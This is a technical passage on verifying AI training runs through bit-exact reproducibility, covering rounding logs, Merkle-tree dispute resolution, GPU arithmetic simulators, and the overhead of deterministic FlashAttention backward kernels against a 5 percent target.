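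The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They used three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti. Every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights when they used both rounding and the log, but rounding alone did not achieve this. The table gives figures for one training step.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
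|---|---|---|
| Original time | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Entries the auditor had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |

The original times leave out rounding and disk writes but may already include 64-bit arithmetic. If they do, the full overhead is larger, because GPUs run 64-bit arithmetic many times more slowly than the 16-bit arithmetic common in large training runs.

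The log would also be huge for a large model. The GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens, so its log took about 39 KB per token. Llama 3.1 405B has about 10 times as many layers, each about 21 times as wide. If the log grows in proportion to both, a step of one million tokens would need roughly 9 TB, about twice the space needed to store dQ.

To settle disputes, the trainer and the auditor each hash the weights at regular checkpoints and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots differ, they compare hashes one level down, follow the earliest branch that differs, and repeat until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. A judge then needs to rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. This works only if the client finds at least one honest auditor and the trainer shows that auditor the weights.

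A dishonest trainer could falsify the log. The auditor follows the trainer's choice when its own value is near a midpoint, so n such cases would let the trainer choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is of little use to the trainer, because the cases are rare and the trainer must still use the agreed data and settings. They also found that the weights of models trained on different GPUs differed by 1.1 on average, compared with 133 for models that saw the same data in a different order. A client who accepts any data order has already accepted much larger differences. Even so, about 20 choices per step add up over a long run. The published rule also has the auditor follow the log without checking that its own value is near a midpoint, so unless the auditor adds that check, a false log could shift almost any entry to a neighbouring 32-bit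 number.

In principle, this method removes the need for a fixed order, because rounding hides differences caused by timing as well as hardware. The experiments did not test this, because repeated runs on one type of GPU already matched. They also covered only single-GPU training.

For attention, the trainer might need to log only the final rounding of dQ, which FlashAttention's kernels normally add up in 32 bits and round to 16 bits at the end. At 1.6 bits per entry, this log would take about 0.4 TB for a million-token step, a tenth of the space of dQ itself. But when large positive and negative contributions almost cancel, their rounding errors can exceed the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers, and logging "up" or "down" is not enough to recover the original value. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to the original method, since nothing guarantees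 that errors stay within the extra digits.

### Settling disputes with fixed-order operators

Verde gives the same job to several trainers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The trainers first compare hashes of a few checkpoints. They then rerun the stretch where they diverge, using more closely spaced checkpoints, and continue until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6 percent of the training. They then compare hashes of every operation in the disputed step. The referee recomputes the first operation on which they disagree, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

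The client gets the right result as long as one trainer is honest, but it must pay for the whole job at least twice. Honest trainers must also get identical bits on different GPUs, or the referee would blame one of them for a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operations that add in the same order on every GPU. For a matrix multiplication, RepOps computes different entries of the result in parallel but adds the products for each entry one after another.

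Training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67 percent longer with RepOps on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 percent longer on the older, smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 took 126 percent longer. These figures compare RepOps with NVIDIA's standard library, using 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. RepOps makes results match across GPU models, which is harder than making an attention kernel deterministic, but it does so by fixing the order of additions everywhere.

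Two systems from late 2026 also depend on exact repetition. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), software on the trainer's machines fingerprints the weights at every update and occasionally replays an update. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this took up to 19 percent more time and 11 percent more memory. The proof that honest trainers pass relies on a training step always producing the same output from the same input, which a step with atomic additions doesn't guarantee. In the fast version, verifiers must also trust that the trainer can't tamper with an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machines.

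*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) replayed fine-tuning of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in bfloat16 under deterministic settings, and reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit. The auditor sees the weights and data, and uses the trainer's reported losses and update sizes to choose which steps to replay. Compared with random selection, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests of altered learning rates. In a test of skipped updates, which did not stand out in the reports, the audit took 38 percent longer.

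### Simulating the GPU's arithmetic

An auditor without the trainer's GPU model could simulate it. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how NVIDIA's tensor cores add by feeding them chosen numbers. For example, they chose values that made a group of products cancel to zero. If the group had no effect on the final bits, the hardware must add that group together before adding anything else.

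On Ampere GPUs, the generation that includes the A100, a tensor core working on 16 × 16 tiles adds eight products to the running total and then adds the other eight. Hopper GPUs add all 16 at once and keep 25 binary digits instead of 24. Both generations cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. A simulator built on these rules matched the GPUs exactly in 100,000 random tile multiplications. The simulator covers Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace GPUs, and both 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

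The simulator took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, simulating the multiplications by weight matrices in one training step of Llama 3.1 405B on 2,048 tokens would take 20 days, by a rough estimate. Recomputing the 4,605 sampled entries of a query tensor would take about 0.05 seconds. Simulation is therefore practical for spot checks, and the auditor doesn't have to trust anyone else's hardware.

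Hawkeye does not cover attention gradients. The attention backward pass is mostly matrix multiplications, which the simulator could handle one at a time, but an auditor would also need to reproduce the exponentials, the format conversions and the order in which the kernel combines tiles. Badash and colleagues leave this to future work.

Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a simulator for the forward pass. It includes a 4 GB table of the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input to its exponential instruction. Cankaya compared 71 million intermediate values from an attention block of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with those from a real GPU, and all of them matched. The trainer or operator needs no special deterministic settings, but has to record the GPU model, the weights, the software versions, the batch sizes and how the model was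 split across GPUs.

The method works only if the kernels contain no floating-point atomic additions. When Cankaya ran a compressed version of Qwen3-8B with two different kernels, the outputs repeated exactly with one but varied between runs with the other, which used atomic additions to combine partial results.

The default attention backward pass breaks the same condition when thread blocks add their contributions to dQ. Cankaya also points to atomic additions to dK and dV in some parts of FlashAttention-3's code for Hopper GPUs. The order of these additions depends on which threads are waiting for memory, the cache contents, the clock speed and whether the chip has slowed down because of heat. A simulator would need all of this information about the original run.

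Cankaya's results therefore apply to running a trained model. An auditor could use the same approach for training if the trainer first replaced the atomic additions with additions in a fixed order, but that would bring back the overhead the auditor hoped to avoid.

### Recording the order of additions

The trainer could instead keep the atomic additions and record their order. The figures below are estimates for Llama 3.1 405B. A sequence of 8,192 tokens, split into tiles of 128 rows, has 64 Q tiles and 64 KV tiles. Under a full mask, each dQ tile receives 64 contributions, which can be added in 64! possible orders, so recording the order takes log₂(64!), or about 296 bits, per dQ tile.

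```
64 Q tiles × 128 heads × 126 layers = 1,032,192 dQ tiles
1,032,192 × 296 bits ≈ 306 million bits ≈ 38 MB
```

That is 38 MB per sequence in each training step. A causal mask reduces it to about 17 MB, because early tiles receive fewer contributions.

The calculation assumes that each thread block adds to a whole tile at once. Real atomic additions apply to individual numbers, so block 3 may reach one entry of the tile before block 2 and another entry after it. If each of the 16,384 entries in a tile of 128 rows and 128 columns had its own order, the trainer would have to store 296 bits per entry to reproduce a 16-bit number.

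| What the trainer stores | One sequence of 8,192 tokens | A step of one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One order per dQ tile | 38 MB | 5 GB |
| dQ itself, in a 16-bit format | 34 GB | 4 TB |
| A separate order for every entry | 626 GB | 76 TB |

The last row is the worst case. Neighbouring entries probably often receive their contributions in the same order, so the trainer could compress the log. But the log would need to shrink by a factor of more than 18 to take less space than dQ.

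To log only one order per tile, the kernel would have to let each thread block finish adding to the tile before the next one starts. It could still take the blocks in whatever order they arrive, so they would probably wait less than they do for a fixed turn. The trainer would not have to share the log outside the company, because it could commit to the log with a Merkle root and use it in a zero-knowledge proof. A dishonest trainer could search for orders that round in its favour, but every order would have to include the same contributions, so it could change only the rounding.

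Recording the order of additions during training would remove the need to choose one beforehand. During a replay, however, the kernel would have to make the thread blocks add in the recorded order, or save their contributions and add them in that order afterwards. The trainer would still need a deterministic kernel, but only to replay the steps that the auditor selects.

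## The target of under five percent and the measured cost today

FlashAttention already has a deterministic mode, so a trainer can get identical gradients today by accepting slower training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this mode adds 23 to 82 percent overhead to the backward passes of FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3, and that the overhead grows with sequence length. In OP-4, the fourth of their thirteen open problems, they ask whether anyone can make the attention backward pass "deterministic by construction" with under 5 percent overhead for sequences of 8K (8,192) tokens or more.

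FlashAttention-3 fixes the order of additions by making thread blocks wait for one another. In a kernel that is deterministic by construction, the layout of the computation would fix the result without waiting. The researchers suggest building such a kernel with fixed reduction trees, in which threads combine their numbers in a set pattern, or by reformulating the algebra. The protocol requires only identical bits, computed in an order the checker knows, so a kernel with very short waits would work just as well.

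The 5 percent target is for the overhead of the attention backward kernel alone. That kernel takes up only part of a training step, so making it 82 percent slower slows training by less than 82 percent.

OP-4 doesn't specify a GPU, a mask, a head dimension or a baseline to compare the new kernel with. The useful baseline is the fastest kernel a trainer could otherwise use. A kernel's deterministic mode could be only 5 percent slower than its normal mode, but no company would want it if the kernel ran at half the speed of the best one.

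### Extra time and lost throughput

Some papers report the extra time a deterministic kernel takes, and others report how much throughput (work per second) it loses. The two percentages are close when small and far apart when large:

```
throughput, as a share of normal = 1 / (1 + extra time)
extra time = throughput loss / (1 − throughput loss)
```

| Extra time | Throughput, as a share of normal | Throughput loss |
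|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| 23% | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| 61% | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| 82% | 54.9% | 45.1% |

The third row is the worst case Qiang and colleagues report for FlashAttention-3. They describe it as a 37.9 percent loss of throughput, which means the kernel takes 61 percent longer.

A speedup applies to the total running time, so reducing the overhead from 82 percent to 5 percent requires a kernel to run 1.82 / 1.05 = 1.73 times as fast. Starting from 61 percent, the required speedup is 1.53, and from 23 percent it is 1.17. OP-4 cites the best previous improvement, a speedup of up to 1.28 by Qiang and colleagues. Even if that speedup applied to the 82 percent case, it would leave an overhead of 1.82 / 1.28 − 1, or 42 percent.

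### What a whole training step costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues credit the range of 23 to 82 percent to an appendix that has timings of whole training steps but none of kernels. They trained Llama 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on eight H100 GPUs in one server. They used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each GPU stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. For the deterministic runs, they turned on FlashAttention-2's deterministic mode, fixed the choice of matrix multiplication algorithm, and used a communication method that adds in a fixed order.

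| Sequence length | Normal step | Deterministic step | Difference | Step overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 8.5 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 38.9 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 92.1 ms | 8.2% |

Matrix multiplications account for about 0.8 percentage points of the overhead and communication for almost none. Nearly all the rest comes from attention.

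The researchers don't give a batch size, and it seems to have changed between rows. Doubling the sequence length from 2,048 to 4,096 nearly doubles the normal step time, as it would if each GPU processed twice as many tokens. Doubling it again adds only 13 percent, which fits a constant number of tokens with more attention work for each. A rough count of the arithmetic suggests that each GPU processed two sequences in the first two rows and one in the third, for totals of 4,096, 8,192 and 8,192 tokens. Each GPU would then be running at about a third of its peak speed in all three rows. With two sequences in the last row, or 16,384 tokens, it would have to run at about 70 percent of peak, which is much higher than large training runs usually manage.

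The percentages are still valid, because each compares two runs that presumably used the same batch. But the last row may exaggerate the effect of sequence length. With one sequence instead of two, the GPU has half as many attention heads to process, so it has less other work to do while thread blocks wait for their turn. Qiang and colleagues avoided this problem in their kernel tests by dividing a fixed total of 16,384 tokens into sequences of different lengths.

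### From kernel overhead to step overhead

If attention's backward pass takes a share a of a normal step, then:

```
step overhead ≈ a × kernel overhead + overhead of everything else
```

The 82 percent kernel overhead probably applies to the 8K row, because the overhead grows with length. If so, the fraction a of the step spent in attention's backward pass satisfies 8.2 = 82a + 0.8, which makes a about 0.09. With a kernel overhead of 5 percent, the step overhead would be 0.09 × 5 + 0.8, or about 1.3 percent, mostly from the matrix multiplications.

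Counting operations gives a separate estimate of a. Let d be the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and s the sequence length. The weight matrices of a standard transformer layer hold about 12d² weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass needs 24d² operations per token. Attention compares each query with s keys and averages s values, which takes 4sd operations, and a causal mask halves that to 2sd. The ratio of attention to the other matrix work in the forward pass is therefore:

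```
r = 2sd / 24d² = s / (12d)
```

Llama 7B has a width of 4,096, so r is about 17 percent at 8K tokens. The weight matrices take twice as much work in the backward pass as in the forward pass, because each one needs a gradient for its input and another for its weights. Attention takes 2.5 times as much work in its backward pass as in its forward pass, because it needs five matrix multiplications instead of two. A whole step therefore takes 3 + 3.5r times the forward work on the weight matrices, and attention's backward pass makes up 2.5r / (3 + 3.5r) of the step.

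Dividing the attention part of each measured step overhead by this share gives an estimate of the missing kernel figures.

| Sequence length | Attention backward's share of the arithmetic | Step overhead without matrix multiplications | Implied kernel overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3.3% | 0.8 points | 24% |
| 4,096 | 6.3% | 3.1 points | 49% |
| 8,192 | 11.6% | 7.4 points | 63% |

These estimates fall inside the reported range and rise with sequence length. They are rough because they use attention's share of the arithmetic rather than its share of the time. Attention kernels usually run further below the GPU's peak speed than plain matrix multiplications, so attention's share of the time could be larger and the true kernel overhead smaller. Time spent on communication and weight updates has the opposite effect.

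OP-4 doesn't specify whether 23 to 82 percent means extra time or lost throughput, but the estimates indicate that it almost certainly means extra time. If the kernel lost 82 percent of its throughput, it would take 5.6 times as long, and attention's backward pass could then be only about 2 percent of the step at 8K. That share is much too small for a kernel that does over a tenth of the arithmetic.

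Qiang and colleagues saw a similar gap between kernel and model. Their schedules sped up the deterministic attention kernel by up to 28 percent, but sped up the combined forward and backward passes of a whole transformer layer by only 2 to 10 percent for language models with sequences of 8K to 32K tokens.

### Newer kernels on the same GPU

The step timings used FlashAttention-2, and newer kernels have a lower overhead on the H100. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) reports timings for the normal and deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 on an H100. The table gives the kernel overheads at 8,192 tokens, calculated from the published ratios.

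| Mask | Sequences | Query heads / key-value heads | Head dimension | FlashAttention-3 | FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2 | 32 / 8 | 128 | 25% | 14% |
| Causal | 2 | 32 / 32 | 128 | 25% | 15% |
| Full | 2 | 32 / 8 | 128 | 14% | 7% |
| Causal | 2 | 64 / 8 | 64 | 9% | 4% |
| Causal | 1 | 8 / 2 | 128 | 44% | 15% |

FlashAttention-4 already meets the target of under 5 percent in one of the five cases. The highest figure for FlashAttention-3 comes from the case with a single sequence and few heads, which supports the suspicion that batch size contributed to the 8.2 percent in the Llama test.

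Sequence length matters less here than OP-4 suggests. With 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads, a causal mask and 16,384 tokens in total, the overhead of FlashAttention-3 is 18 percent at a length of 1,024, 25 percent at 2,048, 29 percent at 4,096 and 25 percent at 8,192. The steep rise to 82 percent may be particular to FlashAttention-2 or to the earlier test's setup.

If attention's backward pass takes 9 percent of the Llama 7B step, a kernel overhead of 25 percent would give a step overhead of about 3.1 percent. Switching to a newer kernel could therefore provide almost three quarters of the saving sought in OP-4.

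Achanta also built a deterministic kernel that converts the contributions to dQ into integers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order. Replacing the integer additions with ordinary atomic ones made the kernel only 1 percent faster on average. In the five cases above, the deterministic kernel is between about 1 percent slower and about 3 percent faster than the faster of the two FlashAttention kernels in normal mode. With Achanta's kernel, a training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took within 0.5 percent of the time it took with nondeterministic kernels.

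By these measurements, a kernel that meets the target at 8K tokens has been available for the H100 since September 2026, three months after Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published the target. On a wider set of 24 tests in which every query head has its own keys and values, the kernel averages about 3 percent slower than the fastest nondeterministic kernel, so some individual cases may miss the target. It doesn't run on Blackwell GPUs yet.

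### Scaling up to 405 billion parameters

To estimate the overhead of a frontier training run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply the 1.6 to 8.2 percent they measured on Llama 7B directly to Llama 3.1 405B. But attention's share of the computation depends on the ratio of sequence length to width, and the larger model is four times as wide. Each of its layers holds about 11.9d² weights, which is close enough to 12d² for the same formula to work.

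In the larger model, which has a width of 16,384, attention needs about 4 percent as much forward arithmetic as the weight matrices at 8K tokens, compared with 17 percent in the smaller model. At 128K tokens (131,072), the longest input Llama 3.1 supports, it needs 67 percent as much. The next table gives the resulting step overheads for three kernels, each including 0.8 percentage points for matrix multiplications.

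| Model and sequence length | Attention backward's share of the arithmetic | Step overhead, kernel at 82% | Kernel at 25% | Kernel at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, 8K | 11.6% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8K | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 128K | 31% | 26% | 8.6% | 2.4% |

The first row tests the method. The formula gives 10.3 percent where the measured figure was 8.2 percent, so it probably overstates attention's share somewhat or the true kernel overhead was below 82 percent.

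The direct extrapolation from the smaller model therefore overestimates the overhead at 8K tokens by a factor of two or more, and greatly underestimates it at 128K. Developers usually train on very long sequences only for a short stage late in training, so the average overhead over a run should be closer to the 8K figure.

The kernel overhead could also differ in the larger model. Companies often split each layer of a large model among the eight GPUs of a server, which would leave each GPU with 16 of the 128 query heads and one of the 8 key-value heads. In Achanta's tests of FlashAttention-3, overhead was highest with few heads per GPU. Splitting layers also requires extra communication between GPUs, which is slower when it is deterministic. The Llama 7B test didn't include this communication.

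### What it costs, and why 5 percent

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a training budget of $100 million, within the published range of estimates, $60 million to $120 million, for a run like Llama 3.1 405B. If cost is proportional to time, a step overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent adds $1.6 million to $8.2 million. Hashing adds an estimated $0.5 million to $1.5 million, for a total of roughly $2 million to $10 million.

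On those figures, a kernel with 5 percent overhead would cut the cost of determinism at 8K tokens from $8.2 million to about $1.3 million, saving $6.9 million. After correcting for the larger model's width, the cost would fall from about $3.5 million to $1.0 million, saving $2.5 million. A kernel with 25 percent overhead would achieve most of that smaller saving, bringing the cost down to $1.6 million.

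The researchers don't derive the 5 percent target. Their general requirement is that verification overhead be low enough for a company to accept: "Single-digit-percent overhead, not factor-of-two." A slower kernel could meet that requirement. Matrix multiplications add 0.8 points and hashing adds up to 1.5, so attention could add 7.7 points before the total reached 10 percent. For the 405B model at 128K tokens, this allows a kernel overhead of about 25 percent.

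A stricter limit makes sense for a protocol that has to work at any sequence length. As sequences get longer, attention's backward pass approaches 2.5 / 3.5, or 71 percent, of all the arithmetic in a step. To keep the total below 10 percent at every length, the kernel overhead could be no more than about 11 percent. With a 5 percent kernel overhead, attention would add at most 3.6 percentage points.

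Going much below five percent would also gain little. In the Llama 7B test at 8K tokens, a kernel with 5 percent overhead would lengthen the training step by about 0.45 percent, which is less than the matrix multiplications add and no more than the lowest estimate for hashing. Cutting that overhead to zero would save about $450,000 on a $100 million run with the same proportions. Five percent looks like a sensible round number, and a kernel with 6 or 7 percent overhead would serve the protocol almost as well.

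## Separate passes and separate buffers

Thread blocks contend for dQ because the standard kernel computes all three gradients in one pass over the tile pairs and keeps a single running total for each dQ tile. A deterministic kernel can compute dQ in a separate pass, or give thread blocks their own totals and add them up at the end. Both methods fix the accumulation order without making thread blocks wait for each other as they do in FlashAttention-3, but they require extra arithmetic, memory or data transfer.

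The estimates below assume one sequence of 8,192 tokens, 32 heads with a head dimension of 128, tiles of 128 rows and a full mask. The five matrix products of the backward pass take 2.75 trillion operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move about 3.35 TB per second to and from global memory, so the arithmetic takes at least 2.8 ms. At a more realistic half of peak speed, it takes 5.6 ms. Five percent of that is 0.28 ms, enough time to move about 0.9 GB.

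### Storing the whole score matrix

Unfused attention, used in older programs, runs each equation as a separate kernel and keeps the N × N tables in global memory. It is easy to make deterministic because dQ = α dS K becomes an ordinary matrix multiplication.

The table of weights P alone takes 8,192² × 32 × 2 bytes, or 4.3 GB per layer. Keeping it for all layers of a 32-layer model would take 137 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. A program can save space by recomputing each layer's forward pass when the backward pass reaches it, but it still needs about 13 GB to hold P, dP and dS at once. Doubling the sequence length quadruples these memory requirements.

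Moving the tables takes longer than the arithmetic. The backward pass reads P to compute dV, writes dP, reads P and dP to compute dS, writes dS, and then reads dS twice, for dQ and dK. These seven transfers of 4.3 GB each total 30 GB and take 9 ms. A fused kernel running at half the peak speed would finish in 5.6 ms. With a causal mask, it would need only about 2.8 ms because it could skip the masked half of the table, which ordinary matrix multiplications would still process. The overhead relative to the fused kernel is therefore at least 60 percent without a causal mask and over 200 percent with one.

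*FlashAttention* (2022), the paper that introduced the fused kernel, shows that the unfused backward pass makes on the order of Nd + N² accesses to global memory, while the fused pass makes on the order of N²d²/M, where M is how many numbers fit in the fast memory on an SM. With d = 128 and M around 100,000, the fused count is about one sixth of the N² term, ignoring constant factors.

Unfused attention is still useful for debugging on short sequences, since at 1,024 tokens P takes only 67 MB per layer. Some toolkits offer a slower deterministic option. For example, NVIDIA's documentation for one of its training toolkits, *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, describes settings that switch fused attention and some other operations to deterministic code, which makes training somewhat slower and uses somewhat more memory. The extra memory could come from unfused attention or from separate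 buffers.

### Computing dQ in a second pass

A fused kernel can also go over the tile pairs twice, first by columns and then by rows. *Fused Attention*, a tutorial for the GPU programming language Triton, does this. Each thread block first takes one KV tile and loops over the Q tiles to add up dK and dV. It then takes one Q tile and loops over the KV tiles to add up dQ. Only one thread block adds to each total, and it writes the total out once, so the code contains no atomic additions.

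The second loop has to recompute the scores and dP, because the first loop threw them away:

```
loop over Q tiles:    S, dP, dV, dK    (4 matrix products)
loop over KV tiles:   S, dP, dQ        (3 matrix products)
```

That makes seven products instead of five, or 40 percent more arithmetic. The kernel also computes every exponential twice.

The second loop also rereads K and V, since each of the 64 Q tiles needs all the keys and values for its head. K and V together take 134 MB, so the loop reads 64 × 134 MB, or 8.6 GB, much of it from the L2 cache. But the kernel no longer has to add dQ contributions to global memory. In the standard kernel, each of the 64 KV tiles adds to all of a 32-bit dQ total for the whole sequence. That total also takes 134 MB, so the additions come to 8.6 GB as well. The two-pass kernel replaces 8.6 GB of atomic additions with 8.6 GB of plain reads, so the second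 read of K and V is probably not what makes it slow.

Under a causal mask, the two loops partly balance each other. With n tiles, thread block i processes n − i + 1 Q tiles in the first loop and i KV tiles in the second. It therefore computes 4(n − i + 1) + 3i products, or 4(n + 1) − i. For 64 tiles, the total per block ranges from 196 to 259, whereas the count for the first loop alone ranges from 4 to 256.

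To stay within the 5 percent target, the two-pass kernel would have to do its arithmetic 1.4 / 1.05 = 1.33 times as fast as the standard kernel. That is impossible if the standard kernel already keeps the matrix multiplication units busy more than 75 percent of the time. Below that level, the target might be reachable in principle because dropping the atomic additions saves time, but the kernel would have to make up nearly all of the time added by the extra work. On current evidence, making thread blocks take turns adds less time. Achanta found that the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 took 24 and 19 percent longer on average on an H100.

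Triton's published timings are inconclusive because they include no comparison with atomic additions and the code is not tuned for every case. With a causal mask and 8,192 tokens, the backward pass reaches 95 trillion operations per second at a head dimension of 64 but only 2.6 trillion at 128, probably because the running totals no longer fit in registers and spill into slower memory.

A kernel could avoid the recomputation by saving dS in the first loop and computing dQ from it with an ordinary matrix multiplication. This keeps the number of products at five, but writing and reading dS moves 8.6 GB, which takes 2.6 ms. The two extra products take 1.1 ms at peak speed or 2.2 ms at half that speed, so recomputing is faster, and it avoids storing 4.3 GB for dS.

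### Giving each KV tile its own buffer

The standard kernel can keep its single pass if each thread block writes its contributions to dQ into a separate buffer. After all the blocks finish, a second kernel adds up the buffers in a fixed order. The thread blocks can run in any order because each writes only to its own buffer.

With one buffer per KV tile, this takes 64 × 134 MB, or 8.6 GB, twice as much as the score matrix that fused kernels were designed to avoid storing. For each query and KV tile, the buffer holds 128 numbers of 32 bits each, and the score matrix holds 128 of 16 bits each. Writing the buffers and reading them back moves 17 GB and takes 5.1 ms, nearly as long as the whole standard kernel takes at half its peak speed. Memory grows with the square of the sequence length, to 34 GB at 16,384 tokens.

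Fewer buffers are needed if each thread block processes several KV tiles in turn. A block always adds its own contributions in the same order, so it needs only one buffer for all its tiles. If five thread blocks share the 64 KV tiles of a head, five buffers are enough, and total buffer memory falls from 8.6 GB to 671 MB. Memory then grows only linearly with sequence length.

### What FlashAttention-2's deterministic mode does

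Accounts of FlashAttention-2's deterministic mode differ. Some describe thread blocks adding in turn, as in FlashAttention-3, and others describe stored partial sums. Its code stores partial sums. In normal mode, the program allocates one 32-bit total for dQ. In deterministic mode it allocates several, and chooses the number so that there is at least one thread block for every SM:

```
buffers = SMs / (sequences × heads), rounded up
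```

For one sequence with 32 heads on a GPU with 132 SMs, 132 / 32 rounds up to 5. Five thread blocks then share the KV tiles of each head, and each takes every fifth tile:

```
buffer 1 = tile 1 + tile 6 + tile 11 + … + tile 61
buffer 2 = tile 2 + tile 7 + tile 12 + … + tile 62
…
dQ = (((buffer 1 + buffer 2) + buffer 3) + buffer 4) + buffer 5
```

The order is fixed and public, so an auditor's program could follow it, but the order depends on the number of SMs and on the batch. If a sequence originally ran alongside another and the trainer replays it alone, the kernel uses five buffers instead of three, and the last bits of dQ can change. The same can happen on a GPU of the same generation with fewer working SMs. The audit specification would have to state the number of buffers or everything that determines it.

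The formula can also divide the work badly. One sequence gives 5 × 32 = 160 thread blocks, each with 12 or 13 KV tiles. If an SM runs one such block at a time, 132 blocks start at once and the other 28 wait for a free SM. The last block finishes after about 26 units of time, where a unit is the time one KV tile takes. The normal mode has 2,048 blocks of one tile each, which fill the SMs evenly and finish after 16 units.

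The table repeats this count for larger batches. The last column covers only the uneven division of work.

| Sequences of 8,192 tokens | Buffers | Memory for dQ totals | Thread blocks | Extra time from uneven work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.67 GB | 160 | 63% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 GB | 192 | 34% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.07 GB | 256 | 2% |
| 8 | 1 | 1.07 GB | 256 | 2% |

With eight sequences, there are more heads than SMs. A single thread block handles each head from start to finish, and the deterministic mode needs no more memory than the normal one.

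This may explain much of the overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on Llama 7B, which has 32 heads of dimension 128. Their timings imply a kernel overhead of about 63 percent at 8,192 tokens, where each GPU probably processed one sequence. The count for one sequence under a causal mask gives 65 percent. For two sequences of 4,096 tokens, the count gives 42 percent and the timings imply 49. At 2,048 tokens, the count gives 46 percent but the timings imply only 24, so uneven work can't be the only factor. If it is the main one, the overhead depends more on how many sequences and heads each GPU has than on sequence length. Timing the same kernel with four sequences of 8,192 tokens would test this.

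Dividing the work more evenly would not be enough to meet the target, because private buffers make poor use of the L2 cache. In normal mode, the 132 thread blocks running at once work on two or three heads, whose dQ totals take up at most 13 MB and fit in the 50 MB cache. In deterministic mode, each of the 132 blocks adds to its own 4.2 MB total. Together these totals take up 554 MB, so most additions have to read the old value from global memory and write the new one back. This traffic comes to about 17 GB over the whole kernel, the same as with one buffer per KV tile, so sharing buffers among KV tiles saves space but very little data transfer.

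The GPU can move data while it calculates, so the 5.1 ms of data transfer need not all add to the running time. But the kernel can't finish in less than 5.1 ms, and since the arithmetic takes 2.8 ms at peak speed, the kernel can reach at most about 54 percent of peak. A slow kernel might lose little speed, but a faster one would lose more than 5 percent. Longer sequences don't help, because the arithmetic and the additions to dQ both grow with the square of the length. The kernel could reduce the traffic by combining contributions from several KV tiles on the SM before writing them out, but it has little room to do so, because 32-bit totals for one dK tile and one dV tile already fill 128 KB, half of an SM's registers.

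### Buffers for keys and values

Buffers work much better for dK and dV in models where several query heads share one head of keys and values. FlashAttention-2 uses them for these models in both modes. It computes a separate dK and dV for every query head, stores them in a 16-bit format, and then sums those whose query heads share keys and values. With 32 query heads, the two buffers take 134 MB. Writing and reading them takes about 0.08 ms, or 1.4 percent of a 5.6 ms kernel, which is well within the target. The traffic is small because each thread block writes its dK and dV totals only once, whereas it adds to dQ after every tile pair.

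A variant of Achanta's kernel computes the final sum without a second kernel. When many query heads share a key-value head, the kernel splits the query heads into subgroups, and a thread block for each subgroup stores its partial dK and dV in 32 bits. The last block to finish adds the stored results in subgroup order, so no block has to wait for another. The order of the additions is the same in every run, even though the block that performs them may differ.

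The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a buffer design for sparse attention, in which each query attends only to a selection of the earlier tokens. Different queries select different tokens, so a KV tile no longer has a fixed set of queries that one thread block could work through. Many SMs can therefore contribute to the gradient of the same key-value token, rather than to the same part of dQ, and the usual kernel collects these contributions with atomic additions. DeepSeek instead gives each SM its own accumulation buffer and then sums the buffers deterministically.

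In the dense example, giving each of the 132 SMs a full dQ buffer would take 17.7 GB. Key-value gradients can be far smaller. If all 32 query heads shared one key-value head, a 32-bit copy of dK and dV would take 8.4 MB, and 132 copies would take 1.1 GB. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses its keys and values along the sequence, which reduces the number of gradients to store.

Separate buffers produce identical bits only if each buffer receives the same contributions in the same order on every run. The kernel therefore can't assign the next piece of work to whichever SM is free and add the result to that SM's buffer. If two queries handled by the same SM select the same token, their contributions also need a fixed order.

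*DeepSeek-V4* reports "minimal performance overhead" for its deterministic and batch-invariant kernels as a group, but gives no timings of the attention backward pass with and without the buffers. The estimates for dense attention don't apply here, because the traffic depends on how many tokens each query selects and how often the selections overlap. DeepSeek's design shows that a leading developer considers private buffers practical for sparse attention, but whether the kernel meets the 5 percent target is unknown.

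## FlashAttention-3's fixed order of addition and the DASH schedules

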